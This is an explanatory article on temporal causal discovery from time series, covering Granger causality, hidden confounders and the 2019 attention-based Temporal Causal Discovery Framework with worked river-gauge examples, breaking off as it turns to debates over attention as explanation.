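# Accuracy and explanation in causal discovery with attention-based networks

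## Inferring causes from time series, and what it takes to justify the result

Temporal causal discovery is the attempt to work out, from time series alone, which series influence which others, and often after what delay. A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the hourly level of a river. The surest way to learn whether one quantity affects another is to change the first and observe the second. Climate scientists cannot run such experiments on the atmosphere, and cost or ethics often rules them out in medicine and economics, so researchers in these fields look for causes in data collected without intervening.

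In 1969 the economist Clive Granger gave the field its first workable definition of causation, under which one series causes another if its past helps to forecast the other. Statisticians at first made those forecasts with simple linear equations. Researchers now also use deep neural networks, which can capture relationships that a linear equation misses. Many of these networks contain attention, a mechanism that weights some inputs more heavily than others. A deep network does not produce a list of causes, so researchers have to extract one from its parameters or behaviour, by a procedure known as a read-out, and then show that the list is right.

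### A graph with delays

An invented valley has three hourly records: rainfall (R), the water level at an upstream gauge (U) and the level at a downstream gauge (D). Rain raises the upstream level after two hours, and the water takes another three hours to reach the downstream gauge. Storm drains also carry some of the rain straight to the downstream gauge in one hour.

A causal graph has one node per series and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The lagged graph of the valley, which many authors call a window graph, has three arrows with their delays: R → U at two hours, R → D at one hour, and U → D at three hours. A summary graph drops the delays. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) defines it as having an arrow wherever the lagged graph has one at any delay. Summary graphs can contain loops, since two series may influence each other, but lagged graphs cannot,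 because their arrows only run forward in time.

Rain is a direct cause of the upstream level and, through the drains, of the downstream level. It also affects the downstream level indirectly through the upstream level, with a total delay of five hours. Rain is therefore a confounder of the two levels, meaning a common cause that makes them move together. A cloudburst shows at the downstream gauge after one hour and at the upstream gauge after two, so a rise downstream regularly comes an hour before a rise upstream. A program that has only the numbers may well infer that the lower river drives the upper one, which anyone who knows the valley would reject.

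An analyst who has the rainfall record can correct the mistake. If the rain gauge had been broken, rain would be a hidden confounder, and the analyst couldn't correct the mistake using the two remaining records. Hasan, Hossain and Gani (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data*, give this as a standard way people mistake correlation for causation.

### Granger's comparison of two forecast errors

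Granger causality compares two forecasts of the same series. One uses the past of every recorded series. The other uses the same pasts with one series, X, left out. X Granger-causes Y if the forecast of Y is worse without X. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on the field, write the condition with variances, where Z stands for all the other recorded series:

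$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t},Y_{\le t},Z_{\le t}) \;<\; \mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\le t},Z_{\le t})$$

Numbers make the condition concrete. Measure everything as a departure from its average, and let the valley obey

$$U_t = R_{t-2} + \varepsilon^U_t,\qquad D_t = R_{t-1} + 0.5\,U_{t-3} + \varepsilon^D_t .$$

Rainfall has variance 4, and the amount in one hour is unrelated to the amount in the next. Each noise term ε has variance 1. The best possible forecast of the upstream level then has the following error, depending on which variables' past values it uses.

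| Pasts used to forecast U | Error variance |
|---|---|
| U only | 5.0 |
| U and D | 1.8 |
| U and R | 1.0 |
| U, R and D | 1.0 |

The upstream gauge's own past contains no information about the rain that fell two hours ago, so the first forecast's error is the rain's full variance plus the noise variance, 4 + 1 = 5. Adding the downstream record reduces the error because last hour's downstream level contains that rain plus noise of variance 1. This leaves 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the rain's variance unexplained, for a total error of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Adding the rainfall record leaves only the noise, so the error falls to 1.

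Rain therefore Granger-causes the upstream level, because including it reduces the error from 1.8 to 1.0. The downstream level does not, since the error is 1.0 with or without it. An analyst who had tested only the two gauges would have seen the error drop from 5.0 to 1.8 and drawn an arrow from the downstream level to the upstream level. Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, calls the test on a pair bivariate and the test that includes the other records multivariate. The bivariate test also produces arrows for indirect causes.

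Real records are finite, and extra inputs nearly always shrink the error a little by luck. The classical remedy is an F-test, which weighs the drop in squared error against the number of coefficients that bought it:

$$F=\frac{S_0-S_1}{m}\Big/\frac{S_1}{n-p}$$

Here S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors without and with the extra series, m is the number of coefficients that the extra series adds, p is the number of coefficients in the larger model, and n is the number of forecasts. With 100 forecasts, each using the last five hours of each series, adding D to U alone might lower the sum from 500 to 180. This gives F = (320/5)/(180/90) = 32, far above the 5 per cent threshold of about 2.3. Adding D to a model that already includes both U and R might lower the sum only from 100 to 95, which gives an F of about 0.9, no more than would be expected by chance.

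Testing variables in pairs rather than together affects the results on real data too. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* (Runge, Bathiany and colleagues, 2019) analysed monthly pressure over the West Pacific and air temperatures over the Central and East Pacific. Correlation and bivariate Granger tests both linked all three variables to one another. A multivariate method came closer to the Walker circulation, the loop of winds over the tropical Pacific that physicists had already established by other means.

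### When a predictive link is a causal one

Granger's definition concerns forecasts, but most current work on causality follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for whom X causes Y if setting X from outside would change the distribution of Y. Draining the lower river with a pump would not change the reading at the upper gauge, however well the lower gauge forecasts the upper. Butler and colleagues point out that different systems can generate exactly the same probability distribution. More data and a better forecaster therefore cannot on their own identify which system produced the data, and the analyst has to make assumptions about the system. The proof in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) relies on four assumptions that are common in the field.

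A causal reading also requires that there be no hidden confounder, which is usually the hardest assumption to believe. In the valley without a rain gauge, even the multivariate test has only two series, so the error falls from 5.0 to 1.8 and the test still produces the false arrow. Wang and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that hidden processes may exist as long as they create no false dependence between a series and something that is not its cause. Runge and colleagues point out that finding a link absent requires less, because it does not depend on every common driver being in the record.

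Effects must also take at least one time step. If the gauge keeper wrote down one reading a day, delays of one to three hours would all fall inside a single step, and the order of events would be lost. Runge and colleagues show how this misleads a Granger test, using an example in which Y affects Z one step later and Z affects W within the same step. Y's past helps to forecast W because the inputs leave out the current value of Z, through which Y acts. The test therefore gives a false direct arrow from Y to W. It also misses a real effect of Y on a fourth series because that effect happens within a single step.

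The window of past values has to reach back as far as the longest real delay. A two-hour window would miss the three-hour arrow from the upstream to the downstream gauge. Butler and colleagues warn against simply choosing a very long window, since irrelevant lags add noise and can raise the number of false arrows.

The last of the four assumptions is causal faithfulness, which means that real effects do not cancel exactly. If an operator opened a sluice after rain, and this lowered the downstream level five hours later by exactly as much as water from upstream raised it, rain and the downstream level would show no link at that delay, even though both effects were real. An analyst with a record of the upstream gauge could separate the two effects, but without that record neither would show in the data. Wang and colleagues note that in linear models with Gaussian noise such exact cancellations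 have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random would practically never produce one. This is more reassuring for rivers than for machinery, because engineers design control systems to cancel disturbances.

Most methods also assume that the causal relations stay the same over time. Granger's comparison works badly when a system has no noise. Butler and colleagues give a pair of chaotic equations in which X drives Y, and two successive values of Y are enough to compute the current X. The past of Y then contains whatever X could add to a forecast of Y, so even an ideal forecaster gains nothing from X, and the comparison misses the true arrow from X to Y. Butler and colleagues stress the opposite danger, a false arrow from Y to X.

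### From coefficients to networks

The linear vector autoregression is the model behind the classical Granger test. It forecasts each series as a weighted sum of the recent past of all series:

$$x_{i,t}=\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a^{(k)}_{ji}\,x_{j,t-k}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The coefficient $a^{(k)}_{ji}$ is the weight on source series j at lag k in the equation for target i. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* gives the rule for drawing arrows, which is that j Granger-causes i if at least one of its coefficients in the equation for i is nonzero. With a five-hour window, the equation for the upstream level has fifteen coefficients. The one for rain at lag two is 1 and the other fourteen are 0. This coefficient explains why the graph has an arrow from R to U with a delay of two hours, since one more unit of rain raises the forecast by one unit whatever the other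 inputs are. The explanation is part of the model, so the two are always consistent. In practice, estimates are never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold below which a coefficient counts as zero.

The linear model is limited because many systems are not linear. Rain that barely affects a river when the ground is dry may flood it when the ground is soaked. A single coefficient averages over such conditions, so an influence that raises the target half the time and lowers it equally the other half averages to zero.

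In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran eleven discovery methods more than 110,000 times in all on simulated data, both clean and altered in eight ways, including hidden confounders, measurement error and missing values. No method was best in every scenario, but in most the best was a deep network. Yi and colleagues then removed the nonlinear parts from one of the networks. It remained competitive on data from a linear system, but its accuracy dropped substantially on Lorenz-96, a simplified nonlinear model of the atmosphere.

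The size of that advantage is somewhat uncertain. Yi and colleagues used the true graph to choose each method's settings, which a user with real data could not do, although they reached much the same conclusions with one fixed setting per method. The deep networks needed more careful tuning on linear data. On nonlinear data, they all did much worse when Yi and colleagues rescaled every series to run from 0 to 1. The networks in the comparison were perceptrons, recurrent networks and graph networks, so the result supports flexible forecasters in general but does not establish whether attention helps.

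With a deep forecaster, the user gives up the coefficient. The rain of two hours ago passes through several layers, each of which mixes it with other inputs and applies a nonlinear function, so its effect on the forecast depends on everything else in the window. Typically, none of the network's thousands of parameters stands for "rain, lag two". Runge and colleagues wrote in 2019 that extracting the causes of a phenomenon such as a hurricane from a deep-learning black box is usually not possible. This creates a tension between accuracy and explanation, because the flexibility that lets a network fit a complicated system also removes the coefficient an analyst could have pointed to. A read-out is meant to provide a substitute for the coefficient, but the substitute can be wrong even where the network forecasts perfectly.

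### Attention

Attention looks like a promising substitute because it produces numbers that resemble coefficients. Suppose a network has to forecast the upstream level from a set of input items, for instance one item per series and hour. For each item j the network computes two lists of numbers, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. For the target it computes a third list, the query $q$. The match between query and key sets how much of each value goes into the result:

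$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The dot product $q\cdot k_j$ is large when the two lists point the same way, and d is the number of entries in each list. The fraction, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three items with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weight of 0.67 does not by itself measure the strength of a cause, because a large weight on a value near zero adds almost nothing to the output.

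Authors also use the word attention for a simpler mechanism, a fixed gate. A gate is one learned number per input series that multiplies the whole series before the rest of the network processes it. After training, it stays the same for every forecast, like a coefficient. The Temporal Causal Discovery Framework of 2019 is built around gates of this kind. The weights in the formula, by contrast, change with every input because the network computes them from queries and keys that depend on the data. For example, rain may get a large weight during a storm and a tiny one in a dry week.

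Wang and colleagues regard this as a strength where the causal relations themselves change over time, since one network can then represent several patterns of dependence. But an arrow in a causal graph describes the system at all times, while a recomputed weight applies to one moment, and usually to one layer and one of several parallel attention units within that layer. To produce a single graph, the analyst has to average these weights in some way and choose a cut-off. Both choices affect which arrows appear in the graph, and neither is part of what the network learned.

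### Two claims, two kinds of evidence

Reading an arrow from X to Y out of a network involves two claims. The first is that the network's forecast of Y depends on the past of X, and the second is that X causes Y. They are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other.

The valley without a rain gauge shows the first claim true and the second false. The best linear forecast of the upstream level is then

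$$\hat U_t = 0.8\,D_{t-1} - 0.4\,U_{t-4}.$$

The coefficient 0.8 describes exactly how the model uses the downstream record. If that input changes by one unit, the forecast changes by 0.8. But the lower river still has no influence on the upper one. Better methods for interpreting the model would not help, because the coefficient already describes the model correctly.

Failures in the other direction also occur. If two rain gauges stood side by side with nearly identical readings, a network could forecast from either, and which one it used would depend on chance during training. Or a read-out might ignore the network and rank the series by their correlation with the target. On an easy data set, its arrows could be mostly right without explaining anything about the forecast. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what the output depends on. This property of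 explanations is unrelated to the causal faithfulness assumption about cancelling effects, despite the shared name.

The two claims need different evidence. An analyst can test the first on the network itself, as often as needed, by altering or removing an input and seeing how the forecast changes. Evidence for the second must come from outside the network, through an experiment on the system, knowledge that makes the four assumptions credible, or a trial of the method on data whose true graph is known.

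### Scoring an inferred graph

Most published evidence is of that last kind, and much of it comes from simulations. The most common score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of inferred arrows that are true, and recall is the share of true arrows that the method recovered. Suppose a method returns R → U, R → D and the false D → U for the valley, and misses U → D. Two of the three arrows it inferred are true, and it recovered two of the three true arrows, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

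Computing F1 requires a definite graph, and therefore a cut-off score for including arrows. AUROC can be computed without a cut-off, though a user who needs a graph must still choose one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, there are six possible arrows among three series, excluding those from a series to itself. If the true arrows score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the false ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the true arrow scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.89.

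Neither figure accounts for delays unless it is computed on the lagged graph. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (2025) therefore reports F1 both with and without lags. Another option is to report delay accuracy, the share of correctly found arrows that also have the right delay. Suppose the method above correctly gave R → U a delay of two hours but gave R → D five hours instead of one, because it used the delay of the indirect route. F1 on the summary graph would still be 0.67. On the lagged graph, only one of three arrows would be correct, so F1 would fall to 0.33. Delay accuracy would be one in two.

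## The Temporal Causal Discovery Framework of 2019

The Temporal Causal Discovery Framework trains attention-based networks to forecast time series, then uses them to construct a causal graph that includes the delay between each cause and its effect. It began as Nauta's (2018) master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Temporal causal discovery and structure learning with attention-based convolutional neural networks*. In *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nauta, Bucur and Seifert (2019) compared it with three older methods. They knew of no earlier use of deep learning to infer causes from time series. Researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *SCDM* (October 2026).

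The method first trains networks to forecast the series, then uses their attention scores to select candidate causes. It discards some of these candidates using a permutation test, which shuffles one input in time. For each remaining candidate, it estimates the delay between cause and effect from the network's weights.

### One network for each series

The framework trains N convolutional networks of the same design for N series. Each network receives all N series and forecasts one of them, so the valley would need three networks, one each for rainfall, the upstream level and the downstream level.

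A convolutional network slides a short list of weights, called a kernel, along a series. At each time step, it multiplies the most recent values by these weights and adds up the products. A kernel of size 4 covers the current value and the three before it. Nauta and colleagues let a network use the current values of the other series so that it can detect effects that take less than one time step. For the target series, the network receives only past values, since it could otherwise copy the current value it has to predict. Including these past values lets the framework draw an arrow from a series to itself, which suits quantities that depend on their own recent past.

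An ordinary convolutional network with several inputs blends them in its first layer, after which nobody can say which weight belongs to which series. The framework instead keeps each series in a separate channel with its own kernels, and adds the channels together only at the end. Everything that the rainfall record contributes to a forecast therefore passes through the rainfall channel. Leaving aside nonlinear functions, a network with no hidden layers computes

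$$\hat x_{j,t}=b+\sum_i p_i\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_{i,k}\,\alpha_i\,x_{i,t-k}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of series i, $w_{i,k}$ is the kernel weight at delay k, $p_i$ is the channel's weight in the final sum, K is the kernel size and b is a constant. In the target's own channel, every delay is one step longer. The attention weight acts as a gate and is the same for every forecast. Hidden layers add further convolutions within each channel. Every layer except the first has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output and makes deep networks easier to train.

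### From attention scores to candidate causes

Each attention weight comes from a raw score that starts at 1 and rises or falls during training. A softmax converts the raw scores into weights that are never exactly zero, so training alone cannot rule out a series as a cause. Nauta and colleagues would have preferred binary gates, because a series either is a cause or is not, but gradient-based training needs quantities that vary smoothly. They therefore trained with the softmax and cut off the low scores afterwards.

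The framework sets the cut-off for a target by sorting the raw scores from high to low and finding the largest gap between neighbouring scores. Suppose six series have scores of 2.1, 1.8, 1.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The largest gap is between 1.7 and 0.9, so the top three series become candidates.

Three rules restrict the choice, in order of priority:

- The threshold must be at least 1, the value at which all scores started.
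- With more than five series, the gap must lie in the upper half of the ranking, so that at most half of the series become candidates. True causal graphs tend to be sparse, and 50 per cent worked well in the authors' experiments.
- The gap between the highest and second-highest scores does not count, because one dominant cause might otherwise hide a weaker one.

As a result, each target gets at least two candidates, except where the minimum threshold of 1 takes precedence. The upstream level in the valley has only one cause, rain, so a second candidate would be false and the next stage would have to remove it.

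### The permutation test

A high score does not prove causation, since two effects of one confounder can each help to forecast the other. To tell causes from correlates, the framework randomly shuffles one candidate's values in time, leaves the other series unchanged and reruns the trained network without retraining it. Shuffling preserves the candidate's average and spread but destroys its timing, so the error should rise if the forecast relied on that timing.

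Nauta and colleagues preferred this to deleting the series. In their hypothetical example, the target and one input lie between 0 and 1, while the other inputs are in the thousands. A network might rely on the one input of the right size, and deleting it would then hurt the forecast even if it was not a cause.

The rise in error has to be large relative to what training achieved. Let $L_1$ be the mean squared error after the first pass through the training data, $L_E$ the error at the end of training and $L_S$ the error of the trained network with the candidate shuffled. The framework accepts the candidate as a cause if

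$$L_1-L_S\;\le\; s\,(L_1-L_E).$$

In the 2019 paper, s is called the significance, and a value of 0.8 was found to give good results. It is not a statistical significance level, because it does not give a probability of error.

Suppose the first pass leaves a loss of 1.0 and training brings it down to 0.2, an improvement of 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If shuffling a candidate gives a loss of 0.3, an improvement of 0.7 remains, which is more than 0.64, so the framework rejects the candidate. If shuffling gives a loss of 0.6, an improvement of only 0.4 remains, and the framework accepts it. The dividing line is a loss of 0.36, so shuffling must undo at least a fifth of the improvement from training.

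This rule discards weak causes even when the network has learned them perfectly. In the valley, the upstream level enters the downstream level with a coefficient of 0.5. If the coefficient were 0.2, the downstream level would have a variance of 5.2, and a perfect network would reduce its error from 5.2 to 1.0. Shuffling the upstream record would raise the error to only 1.4, below the required 1.84. For independent inputs, shuffling adds twice the variance that the input explains, because the forecast uses a wrong value in place of the right one. A cause therefore has to account for about a tenth of the explained variance to pass, so if a series had twelve equally strong, independent causes, the rule would discard them all.

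### Reading the delay from the kernels

Because the channels stay separate, each channel's kernel weights apply to only one series. When the network has no hidden layers, the framework takes the delay from the position of the largest weight. For example, if the network for the upstream level has its largest rainfall weight on the value from two hours ago, the estimated delay between rainfall and the upstream level is two hours.

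A kernel of size 4 reaches back only three steps. Hidden layers extend the reach, and the framework spreads their kernels out by dilation, which means skipping values at regular intervals. With kernel size K, dilation coefficient c and L hidden layers, the number of time steps that the network covers, called its receptive field, is

$$R=1+\sum_{l=0}^{L}(K-1)\,c^{\,l}.$$

For K = 4, c = 4 and two hidden layers, this gives 1 + 3 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 64 steps. The same network without dilation would cover 10 steps. The window includes the current value, so it allows for delays of up to 63 steps from another series.

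In a network with several layers, the framework starts at the forecast and works down to the input, following the largest weight in each layer. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with a path that starts at time step 16 in a network with three hidden layers, kernels of size 2 and a dilation coefficient of 2.

| Step length in this layer | Weight on the same time | Weight on the earlier time | Path moves to |
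|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 10 |

The path ends at the input from time step 10, so the delay is 16 − 10 = 6 steps.

The residual connections complicate this reading because each one carries a layer's input to its output at the same time step, which in effect adds 1 to the weight on the same time. In the layer with a step length of 4, that weight would rise from 0.4 to 1.4 and exceed the 1.2 on the earlier time. If the network in the illustration had residual connections in every layer but the first, and the nonlinear functions passed values on unchanged, its strongest route would give a delay of 2 steps, while following the kernel weights alone would still give 6. The delay read-out can therefore differ from what a deep network computes, although a trained network need not have weights like these.

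### Results on simulated finance and brain-imaging data

Nauta and colleagues used two collections of simulated data with known causal graphs. The finance collection has nine data sets, each with 25 series of 4,000 daily returns. A standard model of stock returns generated them, with linear effects and delays of one to three days. The true graphs have 6, 20 or 40 arrows. Nauta and colleagues left out a tenth data set with no causal relations because its F1 would be zero by definition, though it would have been useful for checking whether the framework can return an empty graph.

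The brain-imaging collection has 27 data sets that imitate functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks neural activity through blood flow. Each contains 5 to 15 brain regions and 50 to 5,000 time steps, and the relations are nonlinear. Only six have at least 1,000 steps, and these were also scored separately.

The main competing method was PCMCI, a statistical method. It starts with an arrow from every past value to every series, and deletes an arrow if its two ends are independent after accounting for other likely causes. A final round of tests also accounts for the causes of the proposed cause. tsFCI uses similar tests but allows for hidden confounders, while TiMINo fits equations and checks their residuals. The table gives average F1 on the summary graph.

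| Method | Finance | Brain imaging | Brain imaging, long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, no hidden layers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Framework, one hidden layer | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Framework, two hidden layers | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| tsFCI | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| TiMINo | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the finance data, the framework scored 0.64 and PCMCI scored 0.55. PCMCI's scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 across the nine data sets, so this is at best moderate evidence that the framework is more accurate. On the brain imaging data, PCMCI scored slightly higher, 0.63 to 0.60, even though the authors ran it with a linear test to save computing time. They attribute the framework's lower score to the short series, since a network has many parameters to fit, and its better scores on the long series are consistent with that explanation. PCMCI was also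 much faster, taking 10 seconds per finance data set against the framework's 318, though the two ran on different computers.

A second version of F1 counts an arrow as correct if it joins an indirect cause to its effect. This raises the framework's score on finance from 0.64 to 0.77, while PCMCI's rises only from 0.55 to 0.56. Many of the framework's wrong arrows therefore ran from indirect causes to their effects. Such arrows are a milder mistake than arrows between unrelated series, but a network that receives all the series at once should in principle avoid them. Nauta's thesis had included a separate step to remove indirect causes from the graph.

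The brain-imaging scores are poor evidence that either the framework or PCMCI can find influences between brain regions. Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier note in *A Survey on Causal Discovery for Time Series* that roughly half of the true arrows in this collection run from a series to itself. A graph of only these self-arrows, which can be drawn without seeing the data, would have perfect precision and a recall of about one half. Its F1 would be about 0.65, higher than the framework's 0.60 or PCMCI's 0.63. Later reruns were less favourable to the framework. Its F1 was 0.30 on the same 27 data sets in the survey, and on the synthetic series of *VCDF* (2026) its summary graphs scored below PCMCI's, though its lagged graphs scored about the same.

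The framework's best results were on delays. On finance, the only collection with known delays, it gave the right delay for 98 per cent of correctly found arrows with no hidden layers, 96 per cent with one and 95 per cent with two. PCMCI got all of its delays right. Nauta and colleagues conclude that extra layers hardly affect the accuracy of the delays. But every direct delay in these data is between one and three days, which fits inside the first layer's kernel. The upper layers only had to stay at the same time step, which residual connections make easy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about longer delays, such as 20 steps, which the upper layers would have to represent. Nauta and colleagues list longer delays as a topic for further study.

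### How much the attention scores achieve alone

Nauta and colleagues also scored the graphs without the permutation test, so that every candidate became an arrow. F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.22 on the finance data, but stayed at 0.60 on the brain imaging data and at 0.68 on the long series.

"Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks" attributes the permutation test's greater effect on the finance data to confounders, which are common in those data and very rare in the brain-imaging data. When one series drives several others, attention may select one of these effects as a candidate cause of another, because it carries information about the target. The permutation test can remove that candidate if the network also receives the confounder's series and relies on it instead. With few confounders, the test has few such candidates to remove.

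The threshold rules probably also contributed. Choosing two candidates for each of 25 targets produces 50 arrows, while some finance graphs have only six true ones. F1 for those graphs could not exceed 2 × 6/(50 + 6) = 0.21, even if all six were among the 50. For graphs with 20 and 40 true arrows, the limits are 0.57 and 0.89, so the rule cannot explain the whole drop unless the sparsest graphs dominate the average. In the brain-imaging data, each series has about two true causes, counting itself, so a minimum of two candidates lowers accuracy little.

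The permutation test did not change the scores on brain imaging. F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.63 when indirect causes count as correct, so the graphs contained arrows for indirect causes that the test evidently failed to remove. Overfitting may be one reason. The framework measures the loss on its training data, and a network that has memorised a short record will do worse when any input changes, whether or not that input matters. Overfitting cannot be the whole reason, because the test made no difference on the long series either.

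Whichever explanation matters more, the finance result is evidence against reading attention scores directly as causes. The networks forecast these series well, with errors on held-out data averaging 0.38 times those of a naive forecast. But their attention scores produced a graph in which most arrows were wrong or missing.

### Why the size of an attention score is arbitrary

A further problem with the scores follows from the architecture and would remain even if there were no confounders. In the forecasting formula, the attention weight $\alpha_i$ and the kernel weight $w_{i,k}$ appear only as a product. For any positive number λ,

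$$(\lambda\alpha_i)\left(\frac{w_{i,k}}{\lambda}\right)=\alpha_i\,w_{i,k}.$$

Multiplying a channel's attention weight by λ and dividing its first-layer kernel weights by λ therefore leaves the forecast unchanged. This holds even with hidden layers, because the first layer has no residual connection. The weighted series reaches the rest of the network only through the first kernel, whose output stays the same.

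The softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so one weight cannot change alone. The weights can still take any positive values that add up to 1, as long as the kernels change to match. The table shows two networks that forecast the upstream level in the valley. In both, each channel has a weight of 1 in the final sum.

| Record | Attention, network A | Kernel weight, network A | Attention, network B | Kernel weight, network B |
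|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, two hours ago | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Upstream level | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Downstream level | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both networks multiply the rainfall from two hours earlier by 1 and ignore everything else, so their forecasts are identical for any data. Network A's largest attention weight is on rainfall, while Network B's is on the downstream level, which has no effect on the forecast. An analyst who ranked the series by attention would therefore get opposite answers from the two networks.

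The minimum threshold of 1 is arbitrary for a similar reason. A softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the attention weights or the forecast, but it would raise many more scores above 1.

In practice, training makes the scores non-random. All raw scores start equal, and a series that helps the forecast tends to gain a larger attention weight and larger kernel weights. Under plain gradient descent, the average raw score would stay at 1, so the threshold would select above-average scores. But the framework uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so the average can drift. Any information in the scores therefore comes from the starting values and the path of training, and a different starting point could produce different scores for the same forecast.

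The later stages do not share this weakness. Rescaling leaves the forecast unchanged for shuffled inputs too, so networks A and B would show the same rise in error in the permutation test. Rescaling also divides all of a channel's first-layer weights by the same number, so the largest weight stays in the same position and the delay does not change. However, the framework tests only the candidates that attention has selected. If rain's score is too low, as it might be in network B, the framework discards the true cause before the permutation test can confirm it.

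### What a shuffled input establishes about the network

The permutation test comes closer to a faithful explanation than the scores do, because it changes an input and measures the effect on the output. A rise in error is direct evidence that the forecast depends on the series. But the framework can reject a series that the network clearly uses. In the example with a final loss of 0.2, it rejects a series even though shuffling it raises the loss by half, to 0.3, and the graph leaves that series out. A missing arrow means only that the series was not a candidate or that its contribution fell below the cut-off.

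A rise of zero would be more informative. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfect predictor scored by squared error, for which the expected rise from freely shuffling an input is zero exactly when the model does not depend on that input.

The size of a rise in error is harder to interpret, because shuffling creates combinations of values that never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues mention data sets in which shuffling produces retired children. In the valley, shuffling the rainfall record would put cloudbursts next to gauge readings from a drought. A shuffled river level would also jump from hour to hour, whereas a real one changes smoothly. The network was not trained on such inputs, so its error on them partly reflects how it extrapolates. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues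 that permutation measures mislead when a flexible model has correlated inputs, which is usual in causal discovery from time series.

Correlation can also produce false positives. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) analyses a linear model with an irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one. An imperfectly trained model gives the irrelevant input some weight, and its measured importance does not shrink to zero however many test cases the analyst adds. The framework counts an input as a cause only if it produces a large rise in error, which gives some protection against such false positives but also excludes weak causes.

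One remedy, which the 2019 method lacks, is to shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. Borgonovo and colleagues first transform each input so that its distribution is bell-shaped, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and convert the result back to the original scale. The altered values then stay within the range of the data and keep their usual relation to the other inputs. This procedure measures the information that an input adds beyond the others, which is close to what Granger's comparison measures.

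### Hidden confounders and the causal claim

Nauta and colleagues describe the shuffled data as an intervened data set and treat the test as a substitute for an experiment. But the shuffle changes only the network's input and does not affect the river. To draw conclusions about the world from the network, they assume that the record includes all genuine causes. Under that assumption, they argue, the test should in theory find only correct causes, because a network given the confounder as input can predict the target without the confounder's other effects.

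In the valley with a broken rain gauge, however, the framework would wrongly conclude that the lower river's level affects the upper river's. The best forecast of the upstream level relies on the downstream record and has an error of 1.8, against 5.0 for always guessing the average. Shuffling the downstream record raises the error to 9.8, well above the 2.44 the framework requires to accept a cause. The framework would report a delay of one hour, which is the difference between the times rain takes to affect the two gauges.

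The paper predicts this failure but proposes a way to detect a hidden confounder that affects two series after the same delay. The two series then move in the same time step, and each network can use the current value of the other series. The framework therefore finds an arrow in each direction, both with a delay of zero. The paper argues that two series cannot instantaneously cause each other, so the pair of arrows must come from a hidden common cause.

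To test this, the authors hid one confounder at a time in two of the finance data sets by replacing its values with zeros. This gave nine pairs of series with a hidden common cause. The framework detected the confounder in all three pairs with equal delays. In two of the six pairs with unequal delays, it drew a false arrow between the effects. In the other four, it drew no arrow because attention had not selected the series as candidates, and the authors suggest that the correlations were too weak. PCMCI drew no false arrows and tsFCI drew three, but neither detected any of the hidden confounders.

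Nauta and colleagues advise caution because the trial covers only two data sets from one collection. The reasoning about zero delays also has a gap. Suppose two river gauges were read once a day, and water from the upstream gauge reached the downstream one within the same day. Today's upstream level would help to estimate today's downstream level, and vice versa, because a correlation within one time step has no direction. The framework could then find the same pair of zero-delay arrows and report a hidden confounder, even though the upstream level directly affects the downstream level.

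The paper describes its causal graph as hypothetical, which an expert or an experiment can then confirm, and says the same applies to any method that uses only observational data. Two unrelated series may happen to move together throughout a record, and a discovery method will probably report a causal link if the data contain no counterexample.

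## Tests of whether attention weights explain a network's output

On the finance data, the attention scores of the 2019 framework gave poor graphs until a permutation test corrected them. That same year, researchers in language processing began to dispute whether attention weights explain a network's output. The dispute concerned small text classifiers, mostly built on recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, and it did not address causes in the world. But it produced tests of whether a network depends on the inputs with the largest weights, and Wang and colleagues still cite it as a reason not to read causal graphs from raw attention.

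A typical classifier in the dispute labelled a film review as positive or negative. Its encoder turned each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state could reflect the whole review. An attention layer combined the hidden states into a weighted sum, which an output layer turned into a label. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map over the words and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the label.

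### Altered attention with unchanged output

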